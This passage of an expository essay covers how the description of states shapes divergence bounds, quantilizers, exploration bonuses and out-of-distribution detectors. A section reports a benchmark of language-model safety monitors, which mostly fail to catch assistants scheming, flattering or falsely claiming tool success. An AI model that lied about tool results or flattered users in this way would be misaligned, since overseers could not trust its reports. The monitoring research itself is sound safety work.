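where the sum runs over the states s, and f is a function that curves upward and equals zero at 1. With continuous states, an integral replaces the sum. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which de Blanc used to compare world models, comes from f(t) = t ln t. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, comes from f(t) = ½|t − 1|. Since an f-divergence depends only on ratios and on the reference probabilities attached to them, a one-to-one re-description leaves it unchanged.

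Developers of language models use KL divergence to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the standard method, which maximises the expected reward of the model's responses minus a penalty proportional to their KL divergence from the base model. Here the states are sequences of text.

### What merging does to a divergence

Merging cells can lower an f-divergence but never raise it. The courier's log gives a reference distribution of 0.60 for dry, 0.36 for rain and 0.04 for ice. Suppose a new timetable has the courier set out before dawn, when wet roads are more likely to freeze, and the probabilities of rain and ice change places. If the model merges the two into "wet", nothing has changed, because "wet" has a probability of 0.40 under both timetables. The KL divergence is 0 and every ratio is 1. With rain and ice separate,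 the divergence is

0.04 ln(0.04/0.36) + 0.36 ln(0.36/0.04) ≈ 0.70 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The largest ratio is now 9, for ice.

The general rule is the data-processing inequality, which has a short proof. Let C be a merged cell, and assume that the reference gives every state in it some probability. Then the ratio P(C)/R(C) is the average of the ratios P(s)/R(s) of the states in C, each weighted by R(s)/R(C). Because f curves upward, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Multiplying by R(C) gives

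R(C) f(P(C)/R(C)) ≤ Σ R(s) f(P(s)/R(s)), summed over the states s in C.

Summing over the cells then gives the result for the whole distribution. The two sides are equal if all the states in each cell have the same ratio. Merging can also never raise the largest ratio, because it averages the ratios within each cell.

So if the new timetable is far from past experience in a coarse model, it is at least as far in every refinement of that model. But a timetable that is close in the coarse model can be arbitrarily far in a refinement, for instance if it leads to a kind of ice to which the reference gives almost no probability.

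In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) uses the inequality to study "best of n", a method that draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many earlier papers assumed that this moves the model exactly ln(n) − (n − 1)/n nats from the reference. Mroueh proves that the formula is an upper bound under realistic assumptions, and exact when the rewards are continuous and distinguish every answer. For n = 2, the formula gives 0.19 nats. But if we record only whether the chosen answer is in the better half, the probability of "better half" rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the divergence is 0.13 nats.

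The inequality also holds for maps that involve chance, as Mroueh notes. This is useful for language models because whatever happens after a response can be treated as such a map, from texts to consequences. If readers and machines react to a given text in the same way whichever model wrote it, the divergence between the consequences of two models' texts can't exceed the divergence between the texts themselves. Developers can therefore limit how far the consequences change without first deciding how to divide them into states.

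A policy can have a low KL divergence from the reference and still make some outcomes far more probable. Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million under the reference and one in a hundred under a new policy, a 10,000-fold increase. If the policy changes nothing else, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than half the maximum for best-of-2 sampling.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a type of agent that limits the largest ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem it addresses with an agent that is meant to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over acts. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, takes this distribution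 from human demonstrations. The agent ranks the acts by estimated payoff and keeps the best ones, up to a share q of the reference probability. It then draws one at random, in proportion to the reference probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks a random act from the top 10%, and with q = 1, it imitates the reference.

No act can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the reference. Let c(a) be any cost of act a that is never negative, including one that the designers forgot to mention. If P is the quantilizer's distribution and R the reference, then

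Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (R(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ R(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost under the reference. This holds even if nobody knows what c measures, and c may depend on distinctions that the designers' model lacks. If human traders rarely cause crashes, an agent with q = 0.1 causes them at most ten times as often, whether or not its model contains the concept of a crash.

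No strategy with the same expected payoff can guarantee a better bound on hidden cost than quantilization. *When to use quantilization* explains that an adversary who chose the hidden cost would put all of it on the act with the largest ratio of the agent's probability to the reference probability, so the agent should keep that ratio as low as it can. Subtracting a penalty for improbable acts from the payoff doesn't achieve this. An agent that maximises the difference usually settles on a single act, and if that act had a reference probability of one in a million, its ratio is a million.

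Without the requirement that costs never be negative, the reference's average result may look acceptable only because large hidden benefits offset great harms. A quantilizer could then keep the harms while dropping the benefits. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with badly specified rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop and playing pinball. In all three, agents that maximised the specified reward exploited its flaws, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, possibly because they had to learn from a sample of demonstrations, whereas the guarantee assumes that the agent has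 the exact reference distribution.

The guarantee also depends on which variables the agent checks. Suppose the courier's designers accept any timetable that makes no recorded state more than twice as probable as before, and the model records only "dry" and "wet". The pre-dawn timetable passes because it leaves both probabilities unchanged, with ratios of 1. The check works for a cost that depends only on whether the road is wet, such as damp parcels, because the expected cost stays the same. But if each icy trip causes 100 in repairs and other trips cause none, the expected repair bill rises ninefold, from 4 to 36 per trip, although the designers meant to allow no more than a doubling.

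In general, if no cell becomes more than M times as probable, the expected value of a non-negative cost rises at most M-fold, provided that the cost is the same for all states within each cell. If the cost varies within cells, the check gives no limit, since the new distribution could move all of a cell's probability to its rarest and most harmful state. The same problem arises when acts are described coarsely. If the human drivers in the log took the hill road at 20 km/h, a robot that takes it at 80 km/h can match their choice of roads perfectly, so a bound on the probabilities of "hill road" and "valley road" doesn't limit the risk of crashes caused by speed.

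### What the reference distribution has to specify

A uniform distribution might seem like a neutral reference, but it depends on how the agent counts states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some "corrupt" states. Its quantilizing agent picks a state at random from those with high observed rewards. If k of the N states are corrupt, then under the paper's assumptions the agent loses at most

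1 − (1 − √(k/N))²

of the reward per step in the long run, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the bound is about 0.06.

If a finer model splits that corrupt state into 1,000 and leaves the others whole, 1,000 of the 1,999 states are corrupt, and the same formula gives 0.91. If the model instead splits each of the 999 sound states into 1,000, the formula gives 0.002. The environment is the same in all three cases, but a uniform draw over states has a different probability of landing on a corrupt one in each.

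Counting actions instead of states can also change the result. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a sound state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. With 100 actions, an agent that picks an action at random reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time, while an agent that picks one of the two states at random reaches it half the time.

The strength of the bound also depends on what counts as a single act. If the courier quantilizes each morning's choice separately with q = 0.1, each choice can be up to ten times as probable as under the reference. Over a working week of five independent choices, a particular sequence can be up to 100,000 times as probable. A cost that arises only from such a sequence, such as wearing out the same stretch of road, can rise by the same factor. If the courier instead treats the week's plan as one act,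 the factor is ten, but it needs a reference distribution over weekly plans.

Human behaviour seems like a more natural reference than a uniform distribution, but the designers still have to decide what to condition it on, which is the reference-class problem again. A model of human drivers conditioned only on the day being Tuesday may spread its probability over many routes and speeds. A very accurate model conditioned on everything about one driver's habits and mood may predict a single act with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose between.

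Once the designers have fixed the reference distribution and its variables, they can translate it through a one-to-one re-description without loss, and they can merge cells by adding probabilities. Other changes of model require new numbers, such as how rain's 0.36 divides between drizzle and downpour, or the probability of a landslide. Giving landslides a probability of zero would make the ratio infinite for any plan that could cause one. With four states and a log of 100 trips without landslides, add-one smoothing gives landslides a probability of 1/104 and the Perks rule gives them 1/404. A plan that causes a landslide one morning in ten then has a ratio of about 10 under add-one smoothing and 40 under the Perks rule. If the designers reject plans with ratios above 20, the same log leads them to accept this plan under add-one smoothing and reject it under the Perks rule.

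## What experiments on novelty show

Experiments on programs that judge what is new show how much the description of states matters. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change how the program divides or measures states while keeping the task and the scoring rule fixed. An experiment in which a detector misses something new is harder to interpret. The detector's description may lack the needed distinction, as "wet" doesn't distinguish rain from ice, and then no rule that uses the description can succeed. Or the description may contain the distinction, but the rule uses it poorly. Researchers can tell these cases apart by training a second program on the same description with examples of the novelty included. If the second program spots the novelty, the first one had a weak rule.

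### Cells that are too fine or too coarse

In some video games, the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error may never find it. A common remedy is to give the program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Like an agent that avoids unfamiliar states, this program has to judge which states are familiar.

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, set the exploration bonus at β/√n, where β is a constant and n counts the visits so far to the state's cell. The bonus on the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus on the first. Because game screens rarely repeat exactly, the program turns each screen into a code of k binary digits and counts how often each code appears. It treats the screen as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and each digit records which side of a random plane the point is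 on. Similar screens usually get the same code, which puts them in the same cell, and longer codes make the cells smaller.

The table gives the average scores in two games after 50 million steps.

| | No bonus | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,869 | 3,326 | 4,029 | 3,932 | 4,683 | 1,117 |
| Venture | 121 | 0 | 218 | 142 | 263 | 306 |

Sixteen binary digits allow only 65,536 codes, so screens that mean different things in the game share a code. In Venture, the program scored nothing with these coarse codes, which was worse than its score without a novelty bonus. In Frostbite, 512-digit codes picked up trivial details of the image, so every screen looked new and the score fell to less than half of what it was without a bonus. But 512 digits gave the best score in Venture, so the best code length depends on the game.

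The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of code length, because Tang and colleagues lowered β for longer codes to keep the average bonus about the same. The dip in Venture at 128 digits suggests that small differences between the scores are noise, but the drop in Frostbite is much larger.

Another experiment changed what the codes describe. One version first divides the screen into squares and records each square's average colour, which captures where the objects are. This raised the score from 263 to 616 in Venture, and from 0 to 238 in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with very few rewards. In Solaris it lowered the score from 2,897 to 1,201, below the 2,758 the program scored with no bonus.

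For Montezuma's Revenge, they then designed a code by hand to identify each state, using the player's position, the room number and a few other facts from the game's memory. After 1,000 rounds of training, the average score was 5,661. When they added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms to the code, the average fell to 1,672. Each new arrangement of enemies counted as a new state, so the program collected bonuses for watching the enemies from a distance instead of entering other rooms.

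Adding random numbers to the code instead of the enemies' positions did less damage and gave a score of 3,112. A likely reason is that random numbers make every room look equally new, whereas the enemies' positions reward the program for staying near enemies. The harm therefore depended on what the extra cells tracked as well as how many there were. Tang and colleagues conclude that a good code groups states by relevance to the task rather than appearance. Like the route planner's grouping of the weather, such a code depends on particular objects, because someone has to decide that rooms matter more than distant enemies.

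Go-Explore, a later method, keeps an archive of the cells it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. One version in *Go-Explore* (2019) defines cells by shrinking each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with 8 possible values per pixel, settings chosen for the game Montezuma's Revenge. With the same settings in another game, Pitfall, the program found most of its cells within the first 500 million frames, soon stopped discovering new rooms and never earned a reward. The paper suggests that too many different screens fell into the same cell. With 16 values per pixel, the program visited more rooms and kept finding new cells, but its archive filled all 50 gigabytes of memory and the runs crashed.

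Eight values for each of 88 pixels allow 8^88 possible cells, or about 3 × 10^79. Different situations can still fall into the same cell if shrinking the screen removes the details that distinguish them, so counting the possible cells would not have predicted the first failure.

These results are old, and the method later did much better. *First return, then explore* (2020) chose settings between hardly grouping the frames at all and putting them all in one cell, which prevents exploration. Go-Explore then outscored human players on average in all eleven games of its main test and quadrupled the previous best score in Montezuma's Revenge. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) objects that designers still have to tune the width, height and number of pixel values for each game, and proposes a learned representation instead. When two different screens share a cell, the program has to abandon one of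 them. The paper suggests that this may be why only 57 of 100 runs reached the second level of Montezuma's Revenge.

### The likelihood anomaly

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model, which learns a probability density over images, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles, so a density test would rate the house numbers as more familiar.

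This anomaly doesn't by itself show that what counts as familiar depends on the description, because the experiment used pixel coordinates throughout. The model might instead have learned the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh's theorem can't settle this, because it is about specially built coordinates, not ordinary photographs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested whether a better density model detects foreign images better. They fitted one bell-shaped distribution per class to the features of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Features are the numbers that an image classifier computes from a picture before it chooses a label. They then worsened the fit by moving every distribution towards the same round shape, and detection steadily improved as the fit worsened. With another type of generative model,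 trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, a better fit did not consistently improve the detection of other images.

They explain the conflict with a one-dimensional example. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a random foreign case looks more novel to the detector than a random familiar case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A density model with the correct centre, 0, treats values far from 0 in either direction as novel, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred very far below 0 treats every high value as novel. Its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible score here, although it fits the familiar values very badly.

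The wrong model succeeds only because the foreign values are high. If they were centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be about 0.08. This supports the earlier point that a density test contains a guess about where the anomalies come from. Because the example involves no change of coordinates, it shows that the verdict depends on the comparison distribution, not that it depends on the description.

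### What a classifier's features leave out

Many detectors measure how far a classifier's features for a new image are from its features for earlier images. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the familiar data vary little. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then used this distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training rewarded the classifier for separating cats from aeroplanes and trucks but not from dogs, and its features for cats and dogs largely overlapped.

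To find out how often the features cause the errors, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate familiar features from foreign ones, using examples of both. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet and three foreign collections. Even this classifier made errors on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call such errors irreducible for any method that relies on the features. That is slightly too strong, because their second classifier could draw only straight boundaries and a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining cases. But it still had a large advantage over any real detector, which sees no foreign examples in advance.

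Other errors came from the distance measure. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best exposed a particular foreign collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The full set of features already contained the distinction, but irrelevant features obscured it. However, the 32 combinations that worked best for one foreign collection made detection worse for the other two. So a designer who doesn't know what the novelty will be can't choose the best measure in advance.

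Both problems shrink slowly as networks get larger. With one of the largest networks in the study, trained on internet-scale image data, the second classifier still had an error of more than 5% on a difficult foreign collection.

An obvious fix is to add a class for "anything else", like the extra cell that would have held the landslide in the courier's model. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It later put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A trained network can learn the boundary of such a class only from examples.

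Another family of detectors treats an image as novel if the classifier is unsure which label to give it. The main fault of this rule is that it measures uncertainty about the label rather than novelty. The classifier may be unsure about a photograph from the training collection because it shows several objects, and it may confidently give a foreign image a wrong label. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of foreign images.

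The same happened with text. BART, a language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another with 96.3% accuracy. Detectors based on its uncertainty accepted as familiar more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different collection. SNLI contains the same kind of task with different sentences, so whether its examples are new depends on whether the description records the task or the source of the sentences.

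Designers often want the coarser description. Li and colleagues distinguish shifts that bring in a new class, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, from shifts that keep the class, such as a cartoon of a cat. The cartoon is familiar if images are grouped only by kind of animal, but new if drawings are also separated from photographs. Training a classifier to be unsure about foreign images improved its detection of most new classes but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A program can therefore lose useful abilities when it learns to treat too much as new.

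### The coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that when the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had led to the same behaviour during training.

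In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 such levels, where it received 10 points for the coin and nothing otherwise. Whenever a detector gave a high enough score, the mentor chose the next action.

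Five of the seven detectors measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The other two used Deep SVDD, a method that learns a compact region around ordinary examples and flags anything too far from its centre. One was applied to the raw image and the other to the agent's internal features. All seven improved on having no help. But requesting help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five uncertainty detectors and did about as well as the two Deep SVDD detectors. The uncertainty detectors mostly triggered requests for help at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin.

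To see what a good rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs directly on the moved-coin levels to decide when to ask for help. The first, which received the raw image, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received only the agent's internal features, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

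This explains why the new levels looked familiar. When the coin is always at the right, an agent can reach it by always running right, without representing the coin. If the agent's description of a level leaves out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle gets the same description as an ordinary training level. A detector that calls the level familiar is then correct about the states it can distinguish, as the courier is when it files an icy morning under "wet".

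The raw-image detector failed for a different reason. The image contains the coin, and the first of the two extra programs found it there. But the coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters, so moving it may hardly change the detector's score. A better detector would need some way to give a few yellow pixels more weight than a new background.

The game's scores don't measure detection alone. The program that saw only the agent's features did far better than all seven detectors, apparently without any information about the coin. Ledges were good places to ask for help because the coin was often on one. An agent can therefore ask at useful moments without recognising what is new about its situation.

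Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which changed the procedure so that the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold. Under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at each step. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble, which compares several models, did better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

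The step-by-step rule ignores what is on the screen, but the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked. With a probability of 1% per step, the chance is 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. In effect, the agent asks when it has spent a long time on a level without solving it. An ordinary level ends when the agent reaches the wall and takes the coin, but a level with a missed coin continues. Time alone therefore separates many old levels from new ones, while the agent's much richer features leave out the relevant difference.

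Plaut points out that the rule works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, a request for help after a long delay would come too late. He suggests this change as a harder test. His formal guarantees for agents that ask for help don't resolve this problem, because they assume that the agent can measure the similarity between states perfectly.

Changing the training can also help. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents miss the coin less often if it sometimes appears in other places during training. The agent then needs to notice the coin to earn its reward. But the designers had to know in advance that the coin's position was what they needed to vary.

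### Word strings and meanings

One simple way to re-describe a language model's answers is to count meanings instead of sentences. Suppose we ask a model ten times when a bridge opened and get ten differently worded answers, nine giving the year as 1932 and one as 1923. Entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread, depends on whether we count wordings or meanings. If each wording is a separate state, each has probability 1/10 and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. If we merge answers with the same meaning, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to about 0.33 nats, which suggests that the model is much less uncertain about the year than the first count implied.

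The second calculation, semantic entropy, was used by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in 2024 to detect answers that language models make up. Their method draws several answers to the same question and puts two of them in one cell if each implies the other. They found that entropy over meanings predicted wrong answers better than entropy over word strings. Both measures can use the same model and samples, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of coarse-graining. Merging cells can never raise the entropy, so a merge should be judged by whether it removes only irrelevant variation.

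The rule of mutual implication groups answers in a way that suits one purpose. It separates "in 1932" from "in the 1930s" because the first implies the second but not the reverse, although someone who needed only the decade would merge them. Semantic entropy also measures the model's uncertainty, which differs from novelty. If a model gives the same wrong year ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, however unfamiliar the question is.

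### Novelty detectors for language-model monitors

More recent work tests novelty detectors alongside guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation and estimate whether it is unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors catch kinds of failure that are absent from the guard's training data. Commercial guard models are already trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find failures that are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard on about 85,000 conversations that leave out seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, scheming and lies about the use of software tools.

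They added two detectors. The first uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. The second uses the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's internal features for the new conversation and its features for safe training conversations. They set the threshold for every combination so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. They also machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to see how many the monitors would flag by mistake.

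| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught, average of seven kinds | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The translations changed the language of the conversations but kept their meaning, so whether a translated conversation is new depends on whether differences in language count. The guard alone in effect treats safe Swahili conversations the same as safe English ones, while the Mahalanobis detector separates them almost perfectly, and neither is wrong about novelty as such. The guard's 0% result doesn't show that it understands Swahili, because the test contained no unsafe Swahili conversations for it to miss.

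The detectors use different scoring rules as well as different descriptions, so the difference between 10.9% and 98.4% can't be attributed to the descriptions alone. The last row of the table is easier to interpret because Feng and colleagues kept the features and the distance formula the same and only added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data from which the detector learns what is ordinary. False alarms fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average share of unsafe conversations caught remained the same. Changing the reference distribution in this way had almost the same result as merging the two languages, but someone first had to check that the examples were harmless.

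Some failures passed almost every monitor. When an assistant claimed that a failed or nonexistent tool had worked, the guard caught 0.6% of cases. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to only 2.7%, and adding perplexity instead lowered it to 0.1%. The lie is in the text of these conversations, so a detector that reads the text has the information it needs, and the failure is evidence of a weak rule. Perplexity is averaged over all the words, so a few surprising ones make little difference in a long conversation. With flattery, where many words are unusual, adding perplexity raised the share caught from 49.9% to 58.6%.

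The guard's features caused a different problem. In the largest guard that Feng and colleagues examined, the features of ordinary conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling replies lay near the same line, and the Mahalanobis distance helped less with them than with failures far from the line. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network's internal features can lose distinctions that were irrelevant during training. If they are right, flattery is to this guard roughly what the coin was to the agent in CoinRun. The evidence for the guard is weaker, though, because it comes from a two-dimensional picture of the features, and nobody trained a second classifier on all the features to check whether the distinction remained.

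Language-model agents that use tools can also act cautiously without a novelty detector. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) with 12 models and 144 simulated tasks. When the prompt included instructions to quit if the agent couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 3. The agents had no log of past cases and no measure of distance, so the result concerns their judgment of risk more than their judgment of familiarity. Plaut adds that the gain may come from the reminder to be careful rather than the option to quit, because the experiment didn't test a prompt that mentioned safety without mentioning quitting.

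## A changed world and a changed model

When the coin moved in CoinRun, the game changed but the agent's way of describing it didn't. The description can also change while the world stays the same. If the courier fits a better thermometer overnight and starts sorting dry mornings by temperature, the roads and weather haven't changed, but a dry morning that had 60 earlier cases may now have none. An agent that only checks whether its current state has precedents gets the same answer in both situations, even though a changed game may call for caution and a new thermometer usually doesn't. Stuart Armstrong's theory of model splintering tries to cover both kinds of change.

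### Model splintering

Armstrong represents a model by a set of features, such as pressure and temperature, a set of environments to which the model applies, and a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. In his technical note *model splintering formalism*, he calls a new model a refinement of an old one if each old environment has at least one counterpart in the new model and the new predictions, translated back into the old terms, are at least as good as the old ones. This definition covers more than splitting cells, because a refinement may also add environments or only improve the probabilities.

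Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, illustrates the idea with a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount identically for every gas. The more accurate van der Waals equation adds two constants that differ from gas to gas, so "a litre of gas" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. The difference shows when the gas is compressed. For one mole in a litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives 24.9 bar for any gas, while the van der Waals equation gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide.

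Shah treats this one-to-many split as the sign of splintering, but Armstrong's definition is narrower. When an agent carries a goal into a new model, every new state with an old counterpart must keep the old value. If the old model valued a litre of gas at 5, then a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen are each worth 5, without ambiguity. A goal splinters when the new model also contains states without an old counterpart, and there isn't exactly one natural way to extend the goal to them. Suppose a robot learned to fill divers' cylinders "with gas" at a depot that had only air. When someone first connects a tank of pure nitrogen, the robot should use it if "gas" means any gas, but not if it means the gas the depot has always used.

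The definition depends heavily on the word "natural". Armstrong points out that without it, adding a single new object would splinter almost any goal. The goal "count red things" could stay the same or become "count red things except the new one", and both versions agree on everything in the old model. He compares this to grue and asks for simple extensions, but leaves open how to measure simplicity.

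Armstrong uses this definition to restate the out-of-distribution problem. He asks what should happen to an agent's goal when a refinement splinters it, rather than what the agent should do in states unlike its training data. His slides *“Generalised” models* call out-of-distribution behaviour "the current ML [machine learning] version of this problem". In an interview with Daniel Filan, episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he puts all such changes on one continuum, from the question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car to a new physics.

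### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman, who also works on AI safety, thinks the link between leaving the training distribution and splintering is weak. He imagines a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in small colour pictures. Its training pictures contain only black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by colour. A white cat is outside its training distribution, but seeing one doesn't change the classifier's features or probabilities, and the features could already represent every possible picture. Holtman therefore suggests that splintering is a change a learning system makes to itself, whereas leaving the distribution happens to a classifier from outside. Alternatively, he says, one could call both splintering and accept that it has two causes.

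Armstrong asked why the difference matters, since lessons about one case may apply to the other. Holtman answered that the two cases call for different kinds of prevention. Designers who worry about a changing environment can control what the agent encounters or give it a detector. Those who worry about the agent's own revisions have to change how it learns, for example by defining its reward only over symbols for its sensors and actuators. Holtman agreed that once an agent is in trouble, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching it off. Armstrong was more interested in what the agent could do for itself.

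Armstrong is right that his framework, as defined, covers the white cat. *model splintering formalism* includes refinements that keep the features the same and only enlarge the set of environments, and gives the example of moving from a training environment to a larger test environment. The goal of picking out cats splinters here because "pick the black animals" and "pick the animals shaped like cats" gave the same answers on every training picture but give different answers for the white cat.

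But the theorist enlarges the set of environments, while the classifier keeps applying its one rule and calls the white cat a dog. Holtman is right about where the change happens, and this matters in practice because a program that checks for revisions of its own model would miss the white cat. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, in effect accepts Holtman's alternative. It describes splintering both as a change in the environment and as a problem that arises when a system moves from one imperfect model to another.

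Holtman also observes that we can describe any system as having a fixed set of features by treating every change as a change in its probabilities. A courier that splits rain into drizzle and downpour can make the same predictions as one that always had both categories but no evidence to tell them apart. An alarm triggered by new features would go off only for the first courier, because the second has not changed its model.

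AIXI, the extreme case, gives a weight to every program that could be producing its observations and adjusts the weights after each observation. Armstrong notes that if the evidence began to favor quantum physics over classical physics, AIXI would move weight from some programs to others, as it always does. Nothing in its procedure would mark the transition as special. He takes this as a reason to study the step from one imperfect model to the next, instead of treating every model as an approximation to an ideal one.

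### The four combinations

To tell a new world from a new model, we need a standard for when the world is new. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) count a state of the world as new if its dissimilarity from every earlier state exceeds a threshold. They add that the measure of dissimilarity depends on the task, and that in general only an oracle with access to the true history could apply it.

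Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define novelty as a difference between two environments, without reference to any agent. They argue that researchers could not otherwise test agents with different histories on the same novelty. But they need a formal language to describe the environments, and they concede that it allows several descriptions of the same change. By contrast, according to *NovPhy* (2023), a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA defined novelty as whatever violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, so revising the model can create or remove novelty while the world stays the same.

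In the table below, the world counts as new if the process that produces the agent's situations has changed, even if the agent doesn't record the change.

| | Same model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Same world** | The courier meets an icy morning like the four in its log | The courier adopts a finer model and finds no precedent for an ordinary morning |
| **New world** | A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs sees a white cat | Surgeons begin to transplant hearts, and doctors revise the definition of death |

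The icy morning is rare but not new, and its count stays at 4. The white cat is new, but the classifier labels it "dog", which Boult and colleagues call ignored novelty. Ignoring novelty can be harmless, so a new world isn't always a reason for caution. In their simulation of a cart that balances a pole, an agent designed for one strength of gravity did just as well under moderately different ones, although it kept using the wrong value in its predictions. But a steady sideways force lowered its score.

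Both the world and the model changed in the case of death. According to Franklin and colleagues, people once defined death as the heart stopping, because the permanent loss of responses and the decay of the brain always came with it. Then medicine made it possible for someone's heart to stop and for the person to be walking about the next day, so doctors turned to brain death instead. Once medicine had changed the world in this way, a police program whose model still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

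When the two changes come one after the other, an ambiguity in the goal can go unnoticed. Suppose a sorting robot sees only colour, and in training every red object is a cube and every blue one an egg. It learns to count red objects. It then moves to a factory that also has red eggs, and its goal carries over because it can't see shapes. Later it gains a shape sensor, and "count red objects" carries over again. Neither step splinters the goal, but the training examples fit "count cubes" equally well. Armstrong therefore advises comparing each new model directly with the training environment rather than with the previous model.

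### A routine without precedent

The remaining combination, an old world under a new model, is the hardest to handle. Suppose the courier replaces its three weather headings with 1,000 kinds of road surface. On the first morning the road is kind 417, which isn't in the log because the log contains only "dry", "rain" and "ice". Boult and colleagues use the term "faux novelty" for cases where the agent registers something new but the world isn't new. Their example is a transmission glitch that corrupts the image of a familiar scene. The courier can't dismiss kind 417 as a glitch, because the finer model may be more accurate than the old one.

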